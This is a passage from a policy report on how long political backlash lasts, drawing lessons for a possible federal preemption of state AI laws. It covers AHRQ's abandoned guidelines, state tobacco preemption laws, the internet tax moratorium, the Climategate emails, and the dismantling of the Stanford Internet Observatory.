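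In December 1999 Congress renamed AHCPR the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Congressional staff had put "policy" in the original name to make the agency sound like more than a research office, and Congress removed the word to make clear that the agency didn't set policy. The same law ended the agency's duty to support guidelines and barred it from mandating national standards of medical practice.

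Much of AHRQ's later money was for a new subject, medical errors. In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that these errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and a Senate subcommittee soon gave AHRQ $50 million to work on the problem. Some researchers complained that Congress was choosing their topics for them. In 2009 Congress also gave AHRQ $300 million to compare treatments, which is close to what the back-pain team had been doing. Meier described the government as returning to a "medical minefield" after 15 years. But AHRQ did not go back to writing treatment guidelines.

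### How long caution lasted

| | Gun-violence research | AHCPR's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Formal restriction | In force since 1996, with a clarification in 2018 | None when the guidelines stopped; a ban on mandating standards since 1999 |
| Loss of money | About 23 years without dedicated CDC funds | Three years below the 1995 budget, or four after inflation |
| Caution of staff | At the CDC, at least several years after the 2013 memorandum | Guidelines stopped in 1996 and had not returned 15 years later |

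The evidence about individual researchers' caution is thinner. The Incidental Economist says the attack on AHCPR left researchers "skittish" about back pain, but that is one writer's judgment, not a survey like Kempner's. In *The messenger under attack*, Deyo, Psaty and colleagues (1997) described how interest groups intimidated researchers, drawing partly on their own experience. Richard Deyo had helped develop the back-pain guideline. Bruce Psaty presented a study on the complications of blood pressure drugs at a small scientific meeting in March 1995, and Deyo later described the "relentless attack" from manufacturers that followed. Both stayed in research, so their cases reveal little about scientists who quietly chose a safer topic.

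Both agencies regained their funding long before the disputed work recovered. The CDC got its $2.6 million back, but for work on brain injuries, and AHRQ grew by studying medical errors. Anyone who looked only at the agencies' total budgets would miss the loss of gun research and think the back-pain dispute had ended by 2000.

Officials were also cautious when no rule required it. No law prohibited guidelines when Gaus gave them up, and the Dickey Amendment never prohibited research. Repealing a rule may therefore do little to reassure officials who are afraid of something else. Obama told the CdC in a memorandum that it could study guns, but officials who did so still risked angering the people who controlled their budget. The 2020 appropriation removed much of that risk, because Congress had told them to spend the money on gun research.

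## State bans on local tobacco rules and the federal ban on internet taxes

CDC officials avoided gun research partly out of fear, but a preemption law binds officials whether or not they are afraid. Two American cases show how long such laws can last. Starting in the 1980s, tobacco companies persuaded many states to forbid stricter local rules on smoking and cigarette sales. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access, and although the ban was set to last three years, it is still in force.

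### Why tobacco companies preferred state law

*Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel, Carol and colleagues, 1997) reports that about 1,006 American communities had tobacco ordinances by the end of 1995, and that the industry had responded by promoting bills in 29 states to preempt such ordinances. The industry had only one legislature to persuade in each state, while fighting the ordinances one at a time meant dealing with hundreds of city councils, whose members often listened to residents more than to lobbyists.

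Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the tobacco industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, said, "We could never win at the local level." He said the companies' first choice was federal preemption and their second was state preemption. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017) quotes him and a 1994 internal document in which Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states". Walls explained in the same document, quoted in SourceWatch's *Legislated smoking bans*, that people with fewer places to smoke would smoke less, which would hurt profits.

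In a January 1994 memo, Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris proposed suing San Francisco, starting a "flurry of legislative activity" and putting an initiative on the California ballot, according to a summary in the archive record *California Initiative* (Merlo, 1994). The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the initiative would have invalidated smoking bans in Los Angeles and more than 100 other cities and counties. Voters rejected it that November.

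In public, the industry usually let allied groups argue that businesses in different towns should compete on equal terms. But Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012) note in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* that the industry often introduced preemption bills shortly after a state's first local smoking ordinances. This timing and the internal documents make it much clearer than in most of the AI cases that backlash caused the loss.

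### How many states preempted local rules

Between 1982 and 1996, 31 states passed laws preempting local tobacco rules, according to CDC's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999). About three-quarters of those covering sales to minors took effect between July 1993 and July 1996. The table combines that report with CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies*, which covers the following decade.

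| States preempting local rules on | 1998 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking in workplaces or public places | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Tobacco advertising or marketing | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Young people's access to tobacco | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Any of these | – | 28 | 27 |

Advocates therefore made real progress on smoking but none on advertising or youth access. One possible explanation, according to CDC, is that cities had lost some of their interest in regulating those two subjects by the time states began repealing their smoking preemption, so fewer people were asking for those powers back. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had also suggested that federal law or the First Amendment might block many local advertising rules.

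HHS's *Eliminate policies in states, territories, and DC that preempt local tobacco control* reports that 31 states preempted some local tobacco rules in both 2018 and 2023, while the government's target is zero. This count includes preemption of local licensing rules for shops and leaves out preemption of local advertising rules, so the rise from the earlier count of 27 doesn't mean that four more states adopted preemption.

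By 2022, 25 states also preempted stricter local rules on e-cigarettes, according to Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*. In Ohio, 21 cities sued over a state law that stops them from banning flavored tobacco and vapes, according to Kasler (2026), in *Home rule questions over ban on local flavored tobacco bans*. When the case reached the state supreme court in June 2026, a lawyer for Ohio warned against a "local patchwork", Mahoning Matters reported. Supporters of preempting state AI laws make the same argument.

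The argument for preempting local tobacco rules is sometimes more than an excuse for weak ones. Reason Foundation's *State tobacco and nicotine preemption and public health promotion* argues that cities are banning flavored nicotine products that federal regulators have authorized and that are safer than cigarettes. If those bans lead people to keep smoking, preempting them could improve public health.

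### How long the smoking laws lasted

Crosbie and Schmidt (2020), in *Preemption in Tobacco Control*, found that states had fully repealed 10 of 25 laws preempting local smoking rules, after an average of 11 years. That average underestimates how long such laws last, because it leaves out the 15 that states hadn't fully repealed.

A better estimate starts with the 18 states that preempted local smoking rules at the end of 2001. Mowery and colleagues list how old each law was then. By the end of 2010, preemption had ended in eight of these states, after about 7 to 20 years. The other ten still had at least some preemption in 2021, according to Chakraborty and colleagues. By then their laws were about 26 to 38 years old, with Michigan's the oldest. So more than half of the 18 laws lasted at least 26 years, more than twice the average for repealed laws. This group excludes some later, shorter-lived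 laws, such as Montana's, which lasted about four years, so 26 years is probably too high for preemption laws in general.

Some of the surviving laws became narrower. North Carolina let local governments regulate smoking in government work sites, and Tennessee partly exempted its large cities and counties in 2015. But attempts to fully repeal Tennessee's preemption kept failing in a legislative agriculture committee, whichever party was in control, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. In Oklahoma, Philip Morris listed defeating repeal among its written objectives in 1995, according to SourceWatch's *1995 Philip Morris review of legislative objectives in Oklahoma*. The state exempted government property in 2013 but still preempted other local smoking rules in 2021.

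### How states ended preemption

In 2002 Delaware's legislature became the first to repeal a state ban on local smoking rules, and other states soon followed. CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government Work Sites* covers developments from 2005 to 2009.

| How preemption ended, fully or partly | States |
|---|---|
| Legislature repealed it while passing statewide smoking restrictions | Iowa, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Jersey, North Carolina, Oregon |
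| Legislature repealed it separately | Illinois |
| Voters approved a ballot measure | Nevada |
| State supreme court ruled that the law didn't preempt local rules | South Carolina |
| It expired on schedule | Montana, Rhode Island |

The first row is the best evidence that a weak law with preemption can become stronger. In the 1990s many states had combined preemption with statewide smoking rules full of exemptions. Someone who accepted such a compromise in the hope that legislators would improve it later would sometimes have been right. In Washington, voters banned smoking in most public places in 2005 while preemption remained in force. But that hope would have been misplaced in many other states. At the end of 2009, ten of the 12 states that still preempted local smoking rules had no comprehensive statewide law.

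Montana and Rhode Island show that a temporary ceiling on local rules can end on time. Lawmakers in both states tied the end of preemption to the end of exemptions from a statewide smoking law. In Montana, bars and casinos lost their exemption on 1 October 2009, the same day cities regained their powers. Businesses could have asked the legislature for more time, but they would have had to defend both the exemption and preemption.

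States can also repeal preemption much later. Colorado ended its tobacco preemption in 2019, and voters then approved at least nine local tobacco taxes, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022). Local campaigns could restart quickly once the state allowed these taxes.

### Fewer local laws, and perhaps more smoke

Chakraborty and colleagues tracked local workplace smoking laws from 1999 to 2021 in 18 states that preempted them for some or all of that time. After adjusting for changes over time, they estimated that preemption reduced the number of localities passing such laws by about 0.37 per state per year, or roughly one every three years. Results varied widely by state. In Illinois, two localities passed such laws in the last seven years of preemption, and 27 did in the decade after repeal. In Nevada and Rhode Island, none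 did before or after repeal.

Some local governments found other things to regulate. California's 1994 workplace smoking law had 16 loopholes. By 2018, the cities and counties that acted had closed an average of six, for example by restricting smoking at outdoor events and taxi stands. Wealthier and more urban places did more of this, so preemption may have left poorer communities with less protection.

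The evidence on health is thinner. Mowery and colleagues compared survey answers from 2001 and 2002:

| Survey result | States without preemption | States with preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor workers with smoke-free workplaces | 72.4% | 69.1% |
| Current smokers who favored indoor smoking bans | 44.1% | 35.6% |

After adjusting for other differences between the states, only the gap in smokers' opinions was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debates over local ordinances change people's minds, and that preemption prevents those debates. But strong opposition to bans among smokers could also make it easier for a state to pass preemption. A survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

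A study in Oregon reduces this difficulty by comparing towns within one state. Oregon's preemption law barred towns from passing new smoking ordinances but let them keep the ones they already had. Stark, Rohde and Maher (2007), whose work Mowery and colleagues summarize, tested nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers for a carcinogen found in tobacco. Levels were higher among workers in the towns barred from passing ordinances than among workers in towns with older ones. This is good evidence that the ordinances protected people, but some of the towns without one might never have passed one even if the state had allowed it.

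### From three years to permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 prevented state and local governments from taxing the monthly fee for internet access. It also prohibited taxes that singled out online commerce, as Stupak (2015) explains in *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*. Governments that were taxing internet access before October 1998 could continue.

| Action by Congress | New end date |
|---|---|
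| Original act, October 1998 | October 2001 |
| Renewal, November 2001, after a lapse of about five weeks | 1 November 2003 |
| Renewal, December 2004, after a lapse of 13 months | 1 November 2007 |
| Renewal, 31 October 2007 | 1 November 2014 |
| Several extensions in 2014 | 1 October 2015 |
| Temporary spending law, fall 2015 | 11 December 2015 |
| Short extension, December 2015 | 22 December 2015 |
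| Full-year spending law, December 2015 | 1 October 2016 |
| Trade law, 24 February 2016 | None |

The temporary federal ban on internet taxes lasted more than 17 years before Congress made it permanent. It lapsed twice, but Congress backdated the 2004 renewal to the day the ban had expired, so states had little reason to build a tax system during a lapse.

In 2007 Congress seriously debated letting the federal ban on internet taxes end, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). Opponents of the ban said it cost states revenue, interfered with their tax laws and treated similar services differently, while supporters said it saved businesses paperwork (Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2014)). The politics favored renewal because customers might blame Congress if the ban expired and a new charge appeared on their monthly bills, while the revenue lost by renewing it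 came out of state and local budgets, not the federal one.

The exemption for existing taxes also divided the opposition. States that already taxed internet access could keep doing so, so they had less reason to fight each renewal, and the other states had no revenue to lose. By 2016 only six states still had such taxes, according to The Tax Adviser (2016), so Congress could end the exemption without offending many states. It gave those six until June 2020 to stop collecting the taxes (Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent* (2016)).

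Two of the three extensions of the internet tax ban in 2015 were part of laws that funded the government, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015). To vote against either extension, a member of Congress would have had to vote against the whole spending law. The permanent ban was part of a trade bill, so the Senate's 75 to 20 vote for that bill is a poor measure of support for the ban.

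### How far the comparison with AI goes

A federal ceiling on state AI laws would probably be harder to remove than state bans on local tobacco rules were. Each state could repeal its own ban, and after Delaware did, advocates elsewhere could cite its example. Only Congress can repeal a federal ceiling, and the country has no national ballot measures like Nevada's. Courts could still interpret the ceiling narrowly, as South Carolina's courts did with that state's tobacco law. States also have more lawyers, money and influence in Washington than cities have in state capitals, though these advantages didn't stop Congress from banning state taxes on internet access.

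A federal ceiling on AI rules would also limit experimentation more than state bans on local tobacco rules did. The strictest smoking laws began in cities and spread to states, and a state that banned local rules could still learn from places that didn't. A federal ceiling would stop every state from trying new AI rules on the subjects it covered. Congress could then learn only from foreign laws and the state rules the ceiling left alone.

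The internet-tax case is a better guide to how Congress might renew a three-year AI ceiling than to how voters would react if it expired. Voters wouldn't see a new charge on a bill, and the first rules to return would probably apply to a few large developers. Those developers would still have a strong reason to lobby for renewal, and their allies could attach it to a spending law. A ceiling like Montana's, with stricter duties for companies starting the day it expired, might be harder to extend. The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause did nearly the opposite, because it would have blocked new state rules years before the federal audit system was ready.

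AI is also changing much faster than cigarettes did. A workplace smoking ban that came 11 years late still dealt with much the same product. If an AI ceiling lasted from 2027 to 2038, safety rules written for today's models might be useless by the time it ended. But smoking kills slowly, not in dramatic accidents, so legislators seldom faced sudden pressure to repeal preemption. A serious AI accident could create that pressure within weeks.

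## Attacks on climate scientists and misinformation researchers

A legislature can reverse a preemption law by repealing it, but it can't restore a reputation that way. Surveys, court files and staff changes show how long some of the damage lasted after two attacks on researchers. In 2009, opponents of climate policy presented stolen emails as proof that climate scientists had committed fraud. From 2023, Republicans in Congress and conservative legal groups accused people who studied online misinformation of helping the government censor Americans.

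### The stolen emails

In November 2009 a hacker copied more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit compiled one of the main records of land temperatures but had only three full-time academic staff. An anonymous post on a skeptic blog announced the release on 17 November, about three weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen. Skeptics called the affair "Climategate".

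In the most quoted email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was referring to a decline in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which scientists use for periods before reliable thermometer records, but critics took him to mean a decline in global temperature. Some tree rings implied cooling after about 1960, when thermometers showed warming, and researchers had already discussed this problem in published papers. Jones had joined the tree-ring estimates to thermometer readings for a graph on the cover of a 1999 report. Non-expert readers couldn't tell where the estimates ended and the readings began, which is a fair complaint about the graph but isn't evidence of fraud.

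Eight committees in Britain and the United States investigated, and none found fraud. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (March 2010) concluded that "trick" and "hiding the decline" were informal phrases and that Jones hadn't tried to subvert peer review. But it also found a culture of refusing to share data with skeptics, which the university had supported. The university might have broken freedom of information law, but too long ago to be prosecuted.

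A review led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, reached a similar conclusion in July. It found that the scientists' honesty was "not in doubt", but that they and the university had shown "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" (quoted in Physics Today's *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty*, 2010).

The inquiries also had faults. According to the UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011), a later committee complained that Russell's team hadn't fully investigated whether anyone had deleted emails. It was also unclear whether another panel, which the university had set up to assess the science, had assessed the scientists instead. Although the scientists were falsely accused of fraud, the accusation of secrecy was largely true, so they might have lost some trust even if everyone had described the emails accurately.

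### How fast the public lost interest

William Anderegg of Princeton and Gregory Goldsmith of Oxford used Google Trends, a database of how often people search for a term, to measure public interest in climate change from 2004 to 2013 in English, Chinese and Spanish. Searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to 10% of their peak after 22 days, according to *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014). Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's affairs, which became news at about the same time, faded at the same rate.

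They also found that searches for "global warming hoax" were less common in the year after the emails came out than in the year before. Goldsmith took this as a sign that the affair hadn't made people more skeptical in the long run.

But searches are a poor measure of opinion. Someone who types "global warming hoax" may be looking for a rebuttal, and someone who already believes warming is a hoax has little reason to search for it again. Goldsmith himself urged caution about people's motives in an email quoted in *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* (Hope, 2014).

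Committed skeptics kept writing about the emails. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky counted new or updated pages on the 20 most-read skeptic websites, which rose from 2,169 in 2010 to 5,450 in 2013, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014). Some of that increase may only reflect the websites' growth. DeSmog campaigns against climate denial, but Lewandowsky's conclusion was reassuring for scientists. He warned against mistaking the skeptics' obsession for widespread public interest.

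### Trust among people who followed the story

Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,164 American adults in the fall of 2008 and 1,001 around New Year 2010, about a month after the emails reached the mainstream news. Their paper, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, also reports results from a May 2011 survey.

| Share of American adults | Fall 2008 | New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
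|---|---|---|---|
| Thought global warming was happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Thought humans were the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Were somewhat or very worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusted scientists as a source on it | About 83% | 74% | 76% |

Only about a quarter of Americans had followed the story even a little. Of these, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said they trusted scientists more. The people who lost trust made up about 13% of all adults.

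Conservatives accounted for much of the loss of trust. Among people who followed the story, 80% of conservatives lost trust, compared with 9% of liberals. An individualistic outlook, which usually goes with a dislike of government intervention, predicted the loss even better than political ideology did.

The emails can't explain the whole change between 2008 and 2010. Other pollsters had found belief in global warming falling by spring 2009, months before the hack, and unemployment was rising toward 10%, which gave people something else to worry about. The 53% figure also depends on about 240 people's own accounts of why their opinions changed. Some of the conservatives who blamed the emails may have distrusted climate scientists already.

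By May 2011, belief in global warming had regained half of what it had lost, but trust in scientists had regained only two of nine points, a change within the surveys' margin of error. The surveys are compatible with the search data, since most people forgot the story within weeks while a minority may have kept a lower opinion of climate scientists for much longer. Even then, about three-quarters of Americans trusted scientists on global warming, far more than trusted the news media.

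### Years in court for the scientists

Jones gave up the directorship on 1 December 2009, and the university reinstated him in a comparable post after Russell's report, according to The Washington Times (2010). During the seven months he was out, he and other scientists received death threats, and he said he had thought about suicide several times. He stayed at the university until he retired from his professorship at the end of 2016.

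Michael Mann, an American climatologist who had exchanged emails with Jones, spent much longer dealing with the consequences. His university cleared him in 2010. That April, Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, demanded records from the University of Virginia, where Mann had worked from 1999 to 2005. Cuccinelli suspected fraud in five grant applications but presented no evidence. The university refused, and the state's highest court ruled in its favor in March 2012. A conservative group's separate request for Mann's emails kept the university in court until April 2014.

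Mann also sued two writers who in 2012 had accused him of scientific misconduct. A jury awarded him just over $1 million in February 2024, more than 14 years after the hack, but the judge cut the award to a few thousand dollars the following year. Mann chose to bring that case, so his critics aren't responsible for all of the time it took.

Skeptics had been attacking Mann's research and sending records requests to Jones's unit for years before the emails were stolen. The emails gave them new material, and without the hack, Cuccinelli would have had less reason to investigate Mann, who had left Virginia five years earlier.

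### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Jones's unit is still open, but the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied how people abuse social media, lost most of its staff within about 18 months of coming under attack. The observatory opened in June 2019 with money from the Hewlett Foundation, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group.

In 2020 the observatory, the University of Washington and two other organizations formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track rumors about voting, such as claims that officials had dumped ballots in the trash. The staff, mostly undergraduates, logged each rumor and sometimes reported posts to social media companies. About two-thirds of the time the companies did nothing, and otherwise they mostly added a label, according to *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026). Renée DiResta was the observatory's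 research director and later a defendant in the lawsuit she describes.

In late 2022 Mike Benz, a former Trump official, began using the Foundation for Freedom Online to describe this work as a government censorship plot. The partnership's own report had counted 22 million tweets that spread the most popular rumors, whether or not Twitter removed them. Benz claimed that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. In 2026 the foundation compared AI safety groups to the same "censorship industry".

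Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Stanford and other universities, and his committee published the names of students who had worked on the project. In May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued Stanford, DiResta and several of their partners. Conservative groups sued the observatory or its researchers three times in all, which cost Stanford millions of dollars, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*.

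The observatory's founding director left in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract expire, and Platformer reported that most of the others on the eight-person team had to look for new jobs. Jordan wrote "Free speech wins again!", according to Michigan Public.

Stanford denied that it was closing the Stanford Internet Observatory because of outside pressure. The observatory said in a statement that its founding grants would soon run out and that it was looking for new money. That explanation is plausible, since foundations often pay to start a program and expect other funders to take over after about five years. But the attacks also made it harder to find such funders. Michigan Public cites a Washington Post report that the observatory had struggled to raise money in "an increasingly hostile climate".

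The pattern of cuts is further evidence that the attacks mattered. Stanford kept the observatory's research on child safety, which Jordan hadn't attacked, and ended its rapid tracking of election rumors, which he had. If money had been the only problem, Stanford might have made smaller cuts to both. However, the research interests of Jeff Hancock, the professor who took over, may have influenced the choice.

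### Two court rulings and the canceled grants

On 26 June 2024, 13 days after Platformer's story, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five individuals had claimed that the Biden administration pressured social media companies to remove their posts. A federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, had agreed in July 2023 and restricted contact between many officials and the companies. The Supreme Court threw out his order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the government was likely to cause them further harm. It didn't decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

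The ruling came too late for the observatory's staff and didn't end the lawsuit against them. Two of the five individuals, Jill Hines and Jim Hoft, were also suing Stanford with America First Legal's help. Doughty, who was the judge in that case too, let them collect evidence in December 2024 and dismissed the suit on 1 July 2026, more than three years after it began.

By then the federal government had stopped paying for much of this research. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. On 18 April the National Science Foundation (NSF) said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. It began canceling grants on the subject, along with many on diversity.

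The cause is clearer here than at Stanford because NSF stated its reason. The new rule is about as vague as the ban on using CDC money to "promote gun control", because almost any study of false rumors could help someone remove them.

### The critics' case

Critics argued that universities shouldn't help companies decide which lawful opinions people may read. False claims about an election are usually legal in the United States. The observatory also received federal money, including $748,437 from NSF in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. Government officials were contacting the same companies about some of the same subjects. In those circumstances, a company might find it hard to ignore a Stanford report, even if nobody threatened it.

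People who decide what counts as misinformation also make mistakes. Doughty's *Missouri v Biden Ruling* (2023) lists the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory among the subjects on which the plaintiffs said the government had suppressed speech. Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made, then lifted the ban in May 2021, when more scientists and officials were taking the laboratory theory seriously.

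The evidence against the Stanford researchers turned out to be weak. Hines's content appeared in one entry in the partnership's files, which an analyst had marked as outside the project's scope. Hoft's website appeared in 19, and the researchers reported some of those posts to the companies. But DiResta quotes Doughty, who had accepted much of the critics' argument in 2023, as agreeing in 2026 that the evidence confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for saying that the researchers had coerced anyone.

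Coercion is a high standard, however, and critics can still object to influence that falls short of it. Researchers could avoid most of the problem by publishing their findings without sending them to the companies directly, but this would make the work less useful during an election, when a rumor can spread widely in a few hours.

### What was left in 2026

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
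| Election Integrity Partnership | Covered the 2020 and 2022 elections, then ended |
| The observatory's child safety research | Continued at Stanford under Hancock |
| Its academic journal and annual conference | Continued |
| Stanford Cyber Policy Center, its parent | Became the Tech Impact and Policy Center in September 2025 |
| University of Washington's misinformation center | Still studying election rumors in the fall of 2024 |

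According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's website, the new Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center has a broader scope. In the spring of 2026, it was holding regular public talks and described its mission as advancing "human agency and well-being in the era of social media and AI". Stanford therefore rebuilt a good deal, but not the team that had tracked election rumors.

That team would have had trouble even without the lawsuits. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which many of them used to follow popular posts. Even a well-funded observatory would have had less data on the 2024 election than on the 2020 election.

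### Why the election team didn't return

Public interest in a scandal can fade by 90% in three weeks, but America First Legal's lawsuit lasted 38 months, and the defendants had to search files and pay lawyers regardless of public attention. American courts seldom make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, so Stanford didn't recover the millions it had spent, even though it won.

Funders have little reason to risk supporting this research again. A foundation that funds research on election rumors may have to hand over its emails in the next lawsuit, but probably won't if it funds research on child safety instead. Foundations can also decline to renew a grant without explaining why, and after April 2025, researchers couldn't easily replace that money with a federal grant.

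The universities also supported their researchers in different ways. East Anglia announced within a week of the first news reports that it wouldn't accept Jones's resignation. Stanford paid for its researchers' legal defense, but DiResta says it didn't want to argue their case in public. It could also let her contract expire. Kate Starbird at the University of Washington faced the same lawsuit and similar attacks, but she had a permanent professorship, and her center kept studying elections. Her case suggests that lawsuits and subpoenas alone weren't enough to close a research group. Once Stanford's team had broken up, restarting it would have required a new director, new staff and several years of funding at the same time.

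Some of the people who did remember the accusations later gained power over research. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor and critic of COVID-19 lockdowns, was another of the five individual plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. In 2025 he became director of the National Institutes of Health.

Some critics also doubted that they had won. The day after Platformer's report, the journalist Taibbi (2024) asked in *A Rare Win for Free Speech?* whether the victory was "illusory". The Stanford Review's *Stanford's Cyber Policy Center Coordinates International Internet Censorship* renewed the accusation over a private dinner that the center held for academics and foreign regulators in September 2025, 15 months after DiResta left.
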